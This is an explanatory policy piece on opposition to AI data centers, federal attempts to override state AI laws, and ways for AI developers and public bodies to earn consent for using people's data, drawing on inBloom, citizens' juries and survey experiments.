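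The worry about electricity bills has some basis. In *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, Tran (2026) describes an analysis by the independent watchdog of PJM, which runs the Mid-Atlantic electricity grid. The watchdog attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to demand from data centers, which Tran calculates as $300 to $400 per household. Some analysts blame part of the increase on PJM's poor forecasts and market design. The effect on prices has probably been small in most of the country.

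Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove of data center opponents, "What they oppose is AI," and said people see stopping data centers as the way to stop its development. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) similarly calls the fights over land a proxy for public anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

Pew found that living near a data center hardly changes people's opinion of data centers. That seems to support this view, but it fits the explanation about bills just as well, because a grid spreads its costs over a whole region and a family 100 miles from a data center can pay for it too. A better test would be to ask the same people whether they would accept a data center that raised nobody's bill. Several companies have promised to build such centers, so pollsters could ask now.

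Data center projects most resemble inBloom in how people learn of them. Companies often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements that hide a data center's water and electricity needs until the deal is nearly complete. Residents of Hermantown, Minnesota, learned of a planned Microsoft data center from records showing that officials had discussed it for more than a year. New York officials also made their agreement on pupils' data before parents knew about it. The parents objected to losing control of their children's information, while Hermantown's residents objected to losing control of what happened to their town. A vote against a data center is therefore evidence that people want to be asked, but it does not show what they think about AI training on their data.

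### Attempts to override the states

AI laws have faced several serious efforts in Washington to cancel them, while the student-data laws faced none. In 2025 Republican senators tried to use a budget bill to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Another attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed that December.

President Trump then signed an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order also told the Department of Commerce to look into withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

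Congress had still not acted in 2026 as state sessions were closing. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) told clients that a federal override was unlikely in the near term and that they should plan for 50 different sets of rules. On December 1 CCIA was still asking for "a consistent national approach." It argues that different definitions and duties in each state raise costs and make new products harder to develop. Software companies had the same worry about student-data laws, but so many states copied California's that the companies got much of the uniformity they wanted without a federal law.

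The threat of an override may still have discouraged some states. Between January 1 and July 1, 2026, 29 states passed an AI law, down from 39 in the same period of 2025. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten-state drop. Brennen also found no clear pattern by party or by the broadband money at stake, though one would expect a pattern if the order had deterred the states with the most to lose.

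The order may have had more effect on which subjects states chose. It listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data center infrastructure. States passed many laws on these subjects in 2026, although Brennen thinks both would have drawn attention anyway. For 15 years data center laws did little except grant tax breaks, but they now protect electricity customers from higher prices, limit water use or require outside review. Republican states such as Oklahoma, Idaho and Alabama have passed them too.

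### Money and the race with China

AI companies and their investors also spend far more on elections than anyone spent on student data. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Brookings reports that it began with $140 million to support candidates who favor AI, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

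Some of the AI industry wants regulation, as did some of the companies that sold software to schools. Public First Action funds super PACs that have spent millions on candidates who stress AI safety, and as of April its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Employees of AI companies have also formed the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations for candidates who want stronger rules. The sums on both sides are so large that a legislator who supports either position can expect well-funded opposition.

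This money has had no obvious effect on the fights over data centers. Tran observes that the political groups mostly talk about innovation, regulation and rivalry with other countries, while residents complain about their bills. Companies have tried to answer residents more directly. Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements praising data centers, and several large AI developers signed a compact with the White House, promising to pay the full cost of the new power supply they need. The compact is not binding, so towns cannot enforce it.

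Competition with China is the other argument that student-data laws never faced, since nobody could plausibly have claimed that delaying New York's dashboards would help a foreign rival. Technology executives describe data centers as essential to staying ahead, and the Trump administration treats building them quickly as a matter of national security. The argument is much weaker against a law that makes a chatbot tell a child it is not human than against a nationwide halt to construction, such as the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed. It is strongest there because a national ban would leave developers nowhere in the country to add the computing power that new models need.

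A single town can dismiss the argument with little consequence, since one refusal barely changes how much computing power the country has. But hundreds of refusals could change it, and a state that wanted the projects could then take the decision away from its towns, leaving them as powerless as New York's school districts were over inBloom.

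## What could AI developers and public bodies do to earn consent for using people's data?

People are much more willing to share their data if they are told first, can refuse, and know that an outside body checks how it is used. Explaining a project better does little by itself. Jefferson County explained inBloom at length and still left the project. No set of terms satisfies everyone, and a developer who follows all the advice below may attract more opposition than one who keeps quiet.

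### Which terms matter most

In *Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing*, Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues (2023) asked 5,015 people in 12 European countries to accept or reject hypothetical uses of their health data. Each person judged 16 cases, which varied in who collected the data, who used it and why, what notice or choice people had, and whether a committee reviewed the sharing. The respondents fell into four groups with different priorities.

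The table applies the study's estimates to a technology company that collects health data and uses it to develop a new product. For each set of terms, it adds up the scores, converts the total into each group's chance of accepting, and averages those chances, weighted by group size.

| Terms | Share who would accept |
|---|---|
| No notice, no choice, no review | 11% |
| Notice only | 23% |
| Notice and an opt-out | 34% |
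| Notice, an opt-out and a committee that reviews the sharing and use | 51% |
| The same review, but the company must ask for consent first | 54% |
| Consent and review, with a hospital or doctor collecting the data and academic researchers using it | 68% |

These percentages are rough because the calculation assumes that each term has the same effect regardless of the others, and because respondents were judging imaginary cases during the pandemic. Still, giving notice, offering an opt-out and conducting a review each add 11 to 17 points, while asking for consent in advance adds only about three points beyond an opt-out.

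About 22 percent of the respondents belonged to a group that strongly preferred not to share. Even on the terms that suited them best, their estimated chance of accepting was only about one in five.

### Better explanation

*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 240 people that compared AI systems that were open about how they processed data with systems that were not. People were not significantly more willing to share data with the open systems, and their general trust in AI mattered more.

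In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) tested explanation and choice together. They had 205 Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked them to donate the anonymized conversation to train an open-source Swiss AI model. Some first saw a label, modeled on food labels, that showed where the AI model came from and how the project protected privacy. Others got a dashboard for limiting how their data could be used, and the rest got both or neither.

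Almost 92 percent of people donated with or without the label, and those who saw it did not feel noticeably better informed. But a better explanation had little room to help, because the plain text already satisfied most people and so many were donating.

Some explanations for using people's data do harm. *The power and promise of transparency* (2024) examines citizens' juries on pandemic health data, in which ordinary people, chosen to reflect the population, heard evidence, debated it and made recommendations. The jurors thought the government's appeals to the greater good left people little room to voice concerns, and that this bred cynicism.

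Long discussion works better. For NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025), 106 people spent 18 hours learning and arguing about health records. Learning more tended to make them more comfortable with uses beyond their own care. No public body can do this with everyone, but it can at least explain a plan before adopting it. The principal of a Massachusetts high school held a parents' night on the school's AI policy, which helped prepare the way for a district-wide policy (Education Week, 2026).

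One such success proves little. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas*, which catalogs 360 studies of AI in schools, found no public experiment comparing different messages or messengers, so schools have no good evidence about which explanations work.

### Small pilots

Michael Horn, who sat on inBloom's board, concluded in Education Next that such a project should start with a small investment, grow as districts choose it and look early for evidence of success. A pilot like that could have produced evidence that inBloom's tools helped children learn, which inBloom never had.

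A pilot can still go ahead without consent, as Jefferson County's did when officials volunteered the pupils. Britain's Clinical Practice Research Datalink is a better model because it took records only from family doctors who chose to contribute.

The drawback of relying on volunteers is that they differ from everyone else, so a tool that works in their schools may fail in others. Officials should also announce beforehand which results would end the project. Otherwise parents may reasonably suspect the decision has already been made.

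### A real choice to refuse

The Swiss dashboard made people feel more in control, but it did not clearly change how many donated. Of those who had the dashboard, 93 percent donated, compared with 90 percent of those who did not. Wildemann and Ambach's estimates are too uncertain to show that the dashboard had no effect on donations, although they present statistical evidence that it had none. The estimates are consistent with anything from roughly halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them.

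The high rate also does not predict how people would respond to a company. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and the project was academic and noncommercial. The donation was simulated, though participants learned this only afterwards.

Of the 102 data donors who had a dashboard, 68 percent allowed only academic research, and 60 percent wanted the data deleted once the research was finished. A company that needed commercial rights would have lost about two-thirds of these donors.

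More choices also mean more work. Interviewees in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) wanted both detailed control and a quick form. One felt "powerless" against AI, and several wanted to learn about its use at the start of the consent process.

People who have time to debate the question often prefer an opt-out to an opt-in. The NHS participants did, and they wanted one place where they could refuse everything or adjust the details. An Irish jury of 24 people, which met from September to December 2024 according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), considered AI directly. RTÉ reported that the jury supported automatically including people's health data in AI training, provided that people received clear information and could opt out.

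Opt-in and opt-out systems both have drawbacks. In Louisiana, some pupils' scholarship applications were blocked because their parents never returned the opt-in form, and in England, opt-outs made medical research less reliable.

### Limits on purpose and time

Purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another, addresses the fear that data will be misused later. In the European estimates, acceptance of the company's request, with consent and review, is 54 percent if the data is for a new product and 41 percent if it is for marketing.

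As the sale of Character.AI's chats showed, a purpose limit has to bind whoever holds the data next, including a buyer in bankruptcy.

Deleting data protects people even if a company breaks its promises, because nobody can steal a record that no longer exists. If PowerSchool had deleted old records, many former pupils would have escaped the 2024 theft.

Deleting people's data cannot undo AI training already done on it, so a developer that promises deletion must either keep the data out of training or tell people plainly that they cannot withdraw it afterwards.

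### Independent oversight

In February 2020, two citizens' juries near Sydney considered when governments may share health data with private industry. *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* (Street, Fabrianesi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 38 of the 39 jurors supported sharing, with conditions. Both juries wanted an independent body to decide on companies' applications. One jury proposed that this body consider a company's past behavior when deciding how much access to allow.

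The jurors disagreed more about individual choice. In one jury, seven people wanted an opt-out and 13 would have let the independent panel approve sharing without consent. The other jury thought individual consent was unworkable. Some people will evidently accept trustworthy oversight instead of a right to refuse.

inBloom offered neither. Even the board seat that its planners refused to give a parent might not have helped much, because the other members could have outvoted one parent. The supervisor needs the power to stop the project, and companies should not choose who sits on it.

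*Let’s talk AI* reports on British discussions about using AI with sensitive data held in secure research systems. Participants felt reassured about their privacy by the existing safeguards, but still worried that someone would misuse the data or the AI.

### A share in the benefit

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024) draws on four to six hours with each of 108 English parents and pupils. Participants did not expect payment for a pupil's work, but they felt strongly that companies using it to improve AI should give schools part of the profit.

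Paying individuals is riskier. In *Public preferences for health data sharing governance*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,481 Chinese adults to compare pairs of arrangements for sharing health data, which varied in who held the data, for what purpose, under what protections and with what reward. For routine records, a payment of 50 yuan (about $7) made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose an arrangement, and reward points toward health services made them 24 percentage points more likely.

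For genetic, mental health and similar records, offering cash raised the chance of consent by only 8 percentage points. Offering service points lowered it by 3 percentage points, and offering an honorary certificate lowered it by 11. People may have taken a reward as a sign of hidden risk, though the study did not test that explanation. Strong protections, including confirmation before every use and regular audits, raised the chance of consent by 22 percentage points for sensitive records but had no detectable effect for routine ones.

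The respondents were mostly young, urban graduates. They also had to choose one arrangement from each pair, so the results cannot show that payment would persuade someone who wanted to refuse both.

### Data trusts

A data trust is a body whose trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a national data trust for AI training data. The trust would collect text and images from the internet and license them to commercial developers for a percentage of the developers' revenue. Part of the money could go to artists and others whose work the models had used.

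Supporters of data trusts argue that they would give people more bargaining power. One person's posts make almost no difference to a large model, so a developer can ignore that person's objection. A trust that controlled most of the data could demand audits and royalties, or refuse to share the data.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a trust would need strong political support and that it would lose leverage if developers learned to train on text written by AI. It would also need a way to stop developers from copying the internet themselves. They propose a combination of inspections, possible regulation and incentives for using the trust's data.

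inBloom answered to the states, so it refused to delete Pearl River's records. Trustees with a legal duty to pupils would have had to consider what they and their parents wanted. But a trust would still gather the records in one place, where a single theft could expose them all.

In the Chinese experiment, a neutral agency linked to the government did 8 points better than a public hospital for routine records but 5 points worse for sensitive ones. This is indirect evidence that people may not want a new intermediary for the data they worry about most.

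### The advantage of keeping quiet

Horn also advised innovators to "avoid the limelight." That is sensible advice for a company, since inBloom's openness gave its critics material while PowerSchool drew little protest. By the European estimates, only about one person in nine would accept a company's use of their data without notice or review, but a company that gives no notice avoids having to answer the others' objections.

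In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has said since 1999 that schools may consent on parents' behalf when companies collect young children's data online, according to the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that objects to the policy. This lets a vendor get consent from one official instead of thousands of families.

Companies have often faced few consequences after disputes or breaches involving people's data. Zoom and Adobe ended their disputes within about two weeks and made few concessions. New York City extended a PowerSchool contract less than two years after the company's breach.

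Much of the risk falls on other people. Parents who do not know that a company holds their child's records cannot question the company's security before a theft or object before it trains a model on them. When the public finds out, officials may restrict careful companies along with careless ones. New York City's 2026 moratorium covers pupils' use of every generative AI tool in the lower grades, however open its maker has been.

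Legislators could reduce the advantage by requiring every vendor to publish the same facts before a school signs a contract: what data it collects, who can see that data, how long the vendor keeps it and whether the vendor trains AI on it. Journalists and campaigners would read these facts, though few parents would.

### An AI tutor for a million pupils

A state might want to give one million pupils an AI tutor that keeps their conversations. A similar project is already under way in El Salvador. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced that it would bring its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 public schools there over two years, to tutor over a million pupils (xAI, 2025). Singer (2026) describes governments around the world racing to adopt such tools.

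The company could use the conversations to give the tutor a record of what a child found difficult, to have staff check the tutor's answers for mistakes, and to train its next model.

The English parents and pupils were generally comfortable with companies using classwork and homework to improve AI, as long as families agreed. They rejected the use of names and birth dates, and wanted schools to keep the codes that link work to a particular child. Conversations are more revealing than homework. A child may mention a parent's illness or a friend's name, so removing the pupil's own name would not make the conversation anonymous.

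| Design choice | Objection it answers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft contract and consult families before signing | Nobody asked us | Months of delay, and early opposition |
| Let families refuse, and offer equally good help from a teacher | We had no choice | Staff time for every child who refuses |
| Keep names and linking codes in schools | The company knows who my child is | Secure systems in every district |
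| Delete conversations each summer but keep a short record of skills | A leak could follow my child for life | Less material for finding the tutor's mistakes |
| Train models only with separate permission | My child's words become a company's product | Less training data, which may not represent all pupils |
| Give an independent board power to suspend the tutor | Officials are judging their own project | Salaries, delay and some loss of control |
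| Return part of the company's revenue to schools | The company profits from our children | A higher price or fewer bidders |
| Start with volunteer schools and compare results | Nobody knows whether it works | A year or more of waiting |

Deleting conversations every summer would greatly reduce the amount of data exposed in a breach. If the million pupils are spread evenly over 13 grades, about 77,000 finish school each year. After ten years, a company that deleted nothing would hold conversations from about 1.77 million people, more than two in five of whom would have left school. With yearly deletion, a thief could take at most one year's conversations from the million pupils still enrolled.

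The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most for training. Suppose one family in five, with 200,000 pupils between them, ignores the consent form. An opt-in would keep those pupils' conversations out of training, so the tutor may learn least about children whose parents are hardest to reach. An opt-out would let the company train on their conversations even though their parents never made a decision. Since training cannot be undone, an opt-in is the better rule for it, though an opt-out may be good enough for the tutor's memory.

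Some objections would remain under every choice in the table. A parent who thinks children should learn from people can withdraw their own child but cannot stop the AI tutor from changing how the rest of the class works. Some families distrust the state or the company so much that no promise from either would reassure them.

A state cannot bind its future legislators either, as Louisiana showed when it backed away from its consent rule. The only full protection against a later change of purpose is not to keep the conversations at all, but then the tutor cannot draw on a child's earlier sessions.

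### Who should be able to say no?

Officials often decide on a project before asking the public how to run it. In March 2026, a jury of 30 New South Wales residents spent about 30 hours considering health data. According to the University of Wollongong's *NSW Data Sharing Jury*, the question given to jurors began with a statement that the health service shares data, followed by "How should this be done?"

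Plage, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort, trust and benefit*, want communities to help write the rules, choose which AI projects come first and decide who gets the benefits. This participation amounts to consent only if the public can also reject a project, through an elected body or a direct vote, rather than just suggest improvements.

A power to refuse would not necessarily stop all data sharing. All but one of the Sydney jurors supported sharing on conditions, as did two later Australian juries described in *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research*. But people who volunteer for a jury may be unusually open to persuasion, and only 102 of the 3,043 people the Sydney organizers contacted volunteered. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, an account of a British jury, warns that expert witnesses tend to favor the technology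 they work on.

The case against a public veto is that a few determined people can block something many others would want. Few of New York's districts had formally asked to leave inBloom by the end of 2013, and England postponed its 2021 plan to collect patients' medical records although the great majority never opted out. People rarely campaign for a benefit they have not yet had, so legislators hear mostly from those who fear harm.

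Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports that parents of middle and high school pupils expect schools to teach responsible use of AI, though they also worry about its effect on learning. Banning all AI in schools could therefore deny many families something they want.

On pupils' data, however, the objectors look more like a majority. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) reports that nearly seven in ten parents opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades, test results and other personal information. The poll question did not offer safeguards, and the English discussions suggest that some parents would change their minds if offered them. Even so, a developer cannot assume that parents who stay silent agree.

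New York's officials made the problem worse by not letting parents opt out, so a parent who wanted to keep one child out of inBloom had to stop the whole project. If families can refuse for themselves, an elected body can decide whether a project goes ahead, and a few opponents are less likely to block it.

Individual refusal also protects people whom a majority might overlook. Most of the 106 people in the NHS discussions would have ended patients' right to opt out of having their data used to plan health services. Researchers also interviewed 72 people from groups that such exercises often miss. Among them, transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse were particularly worried that even de-identified records could be used against them. They have more to lose from a leak than most people who would outvote them.
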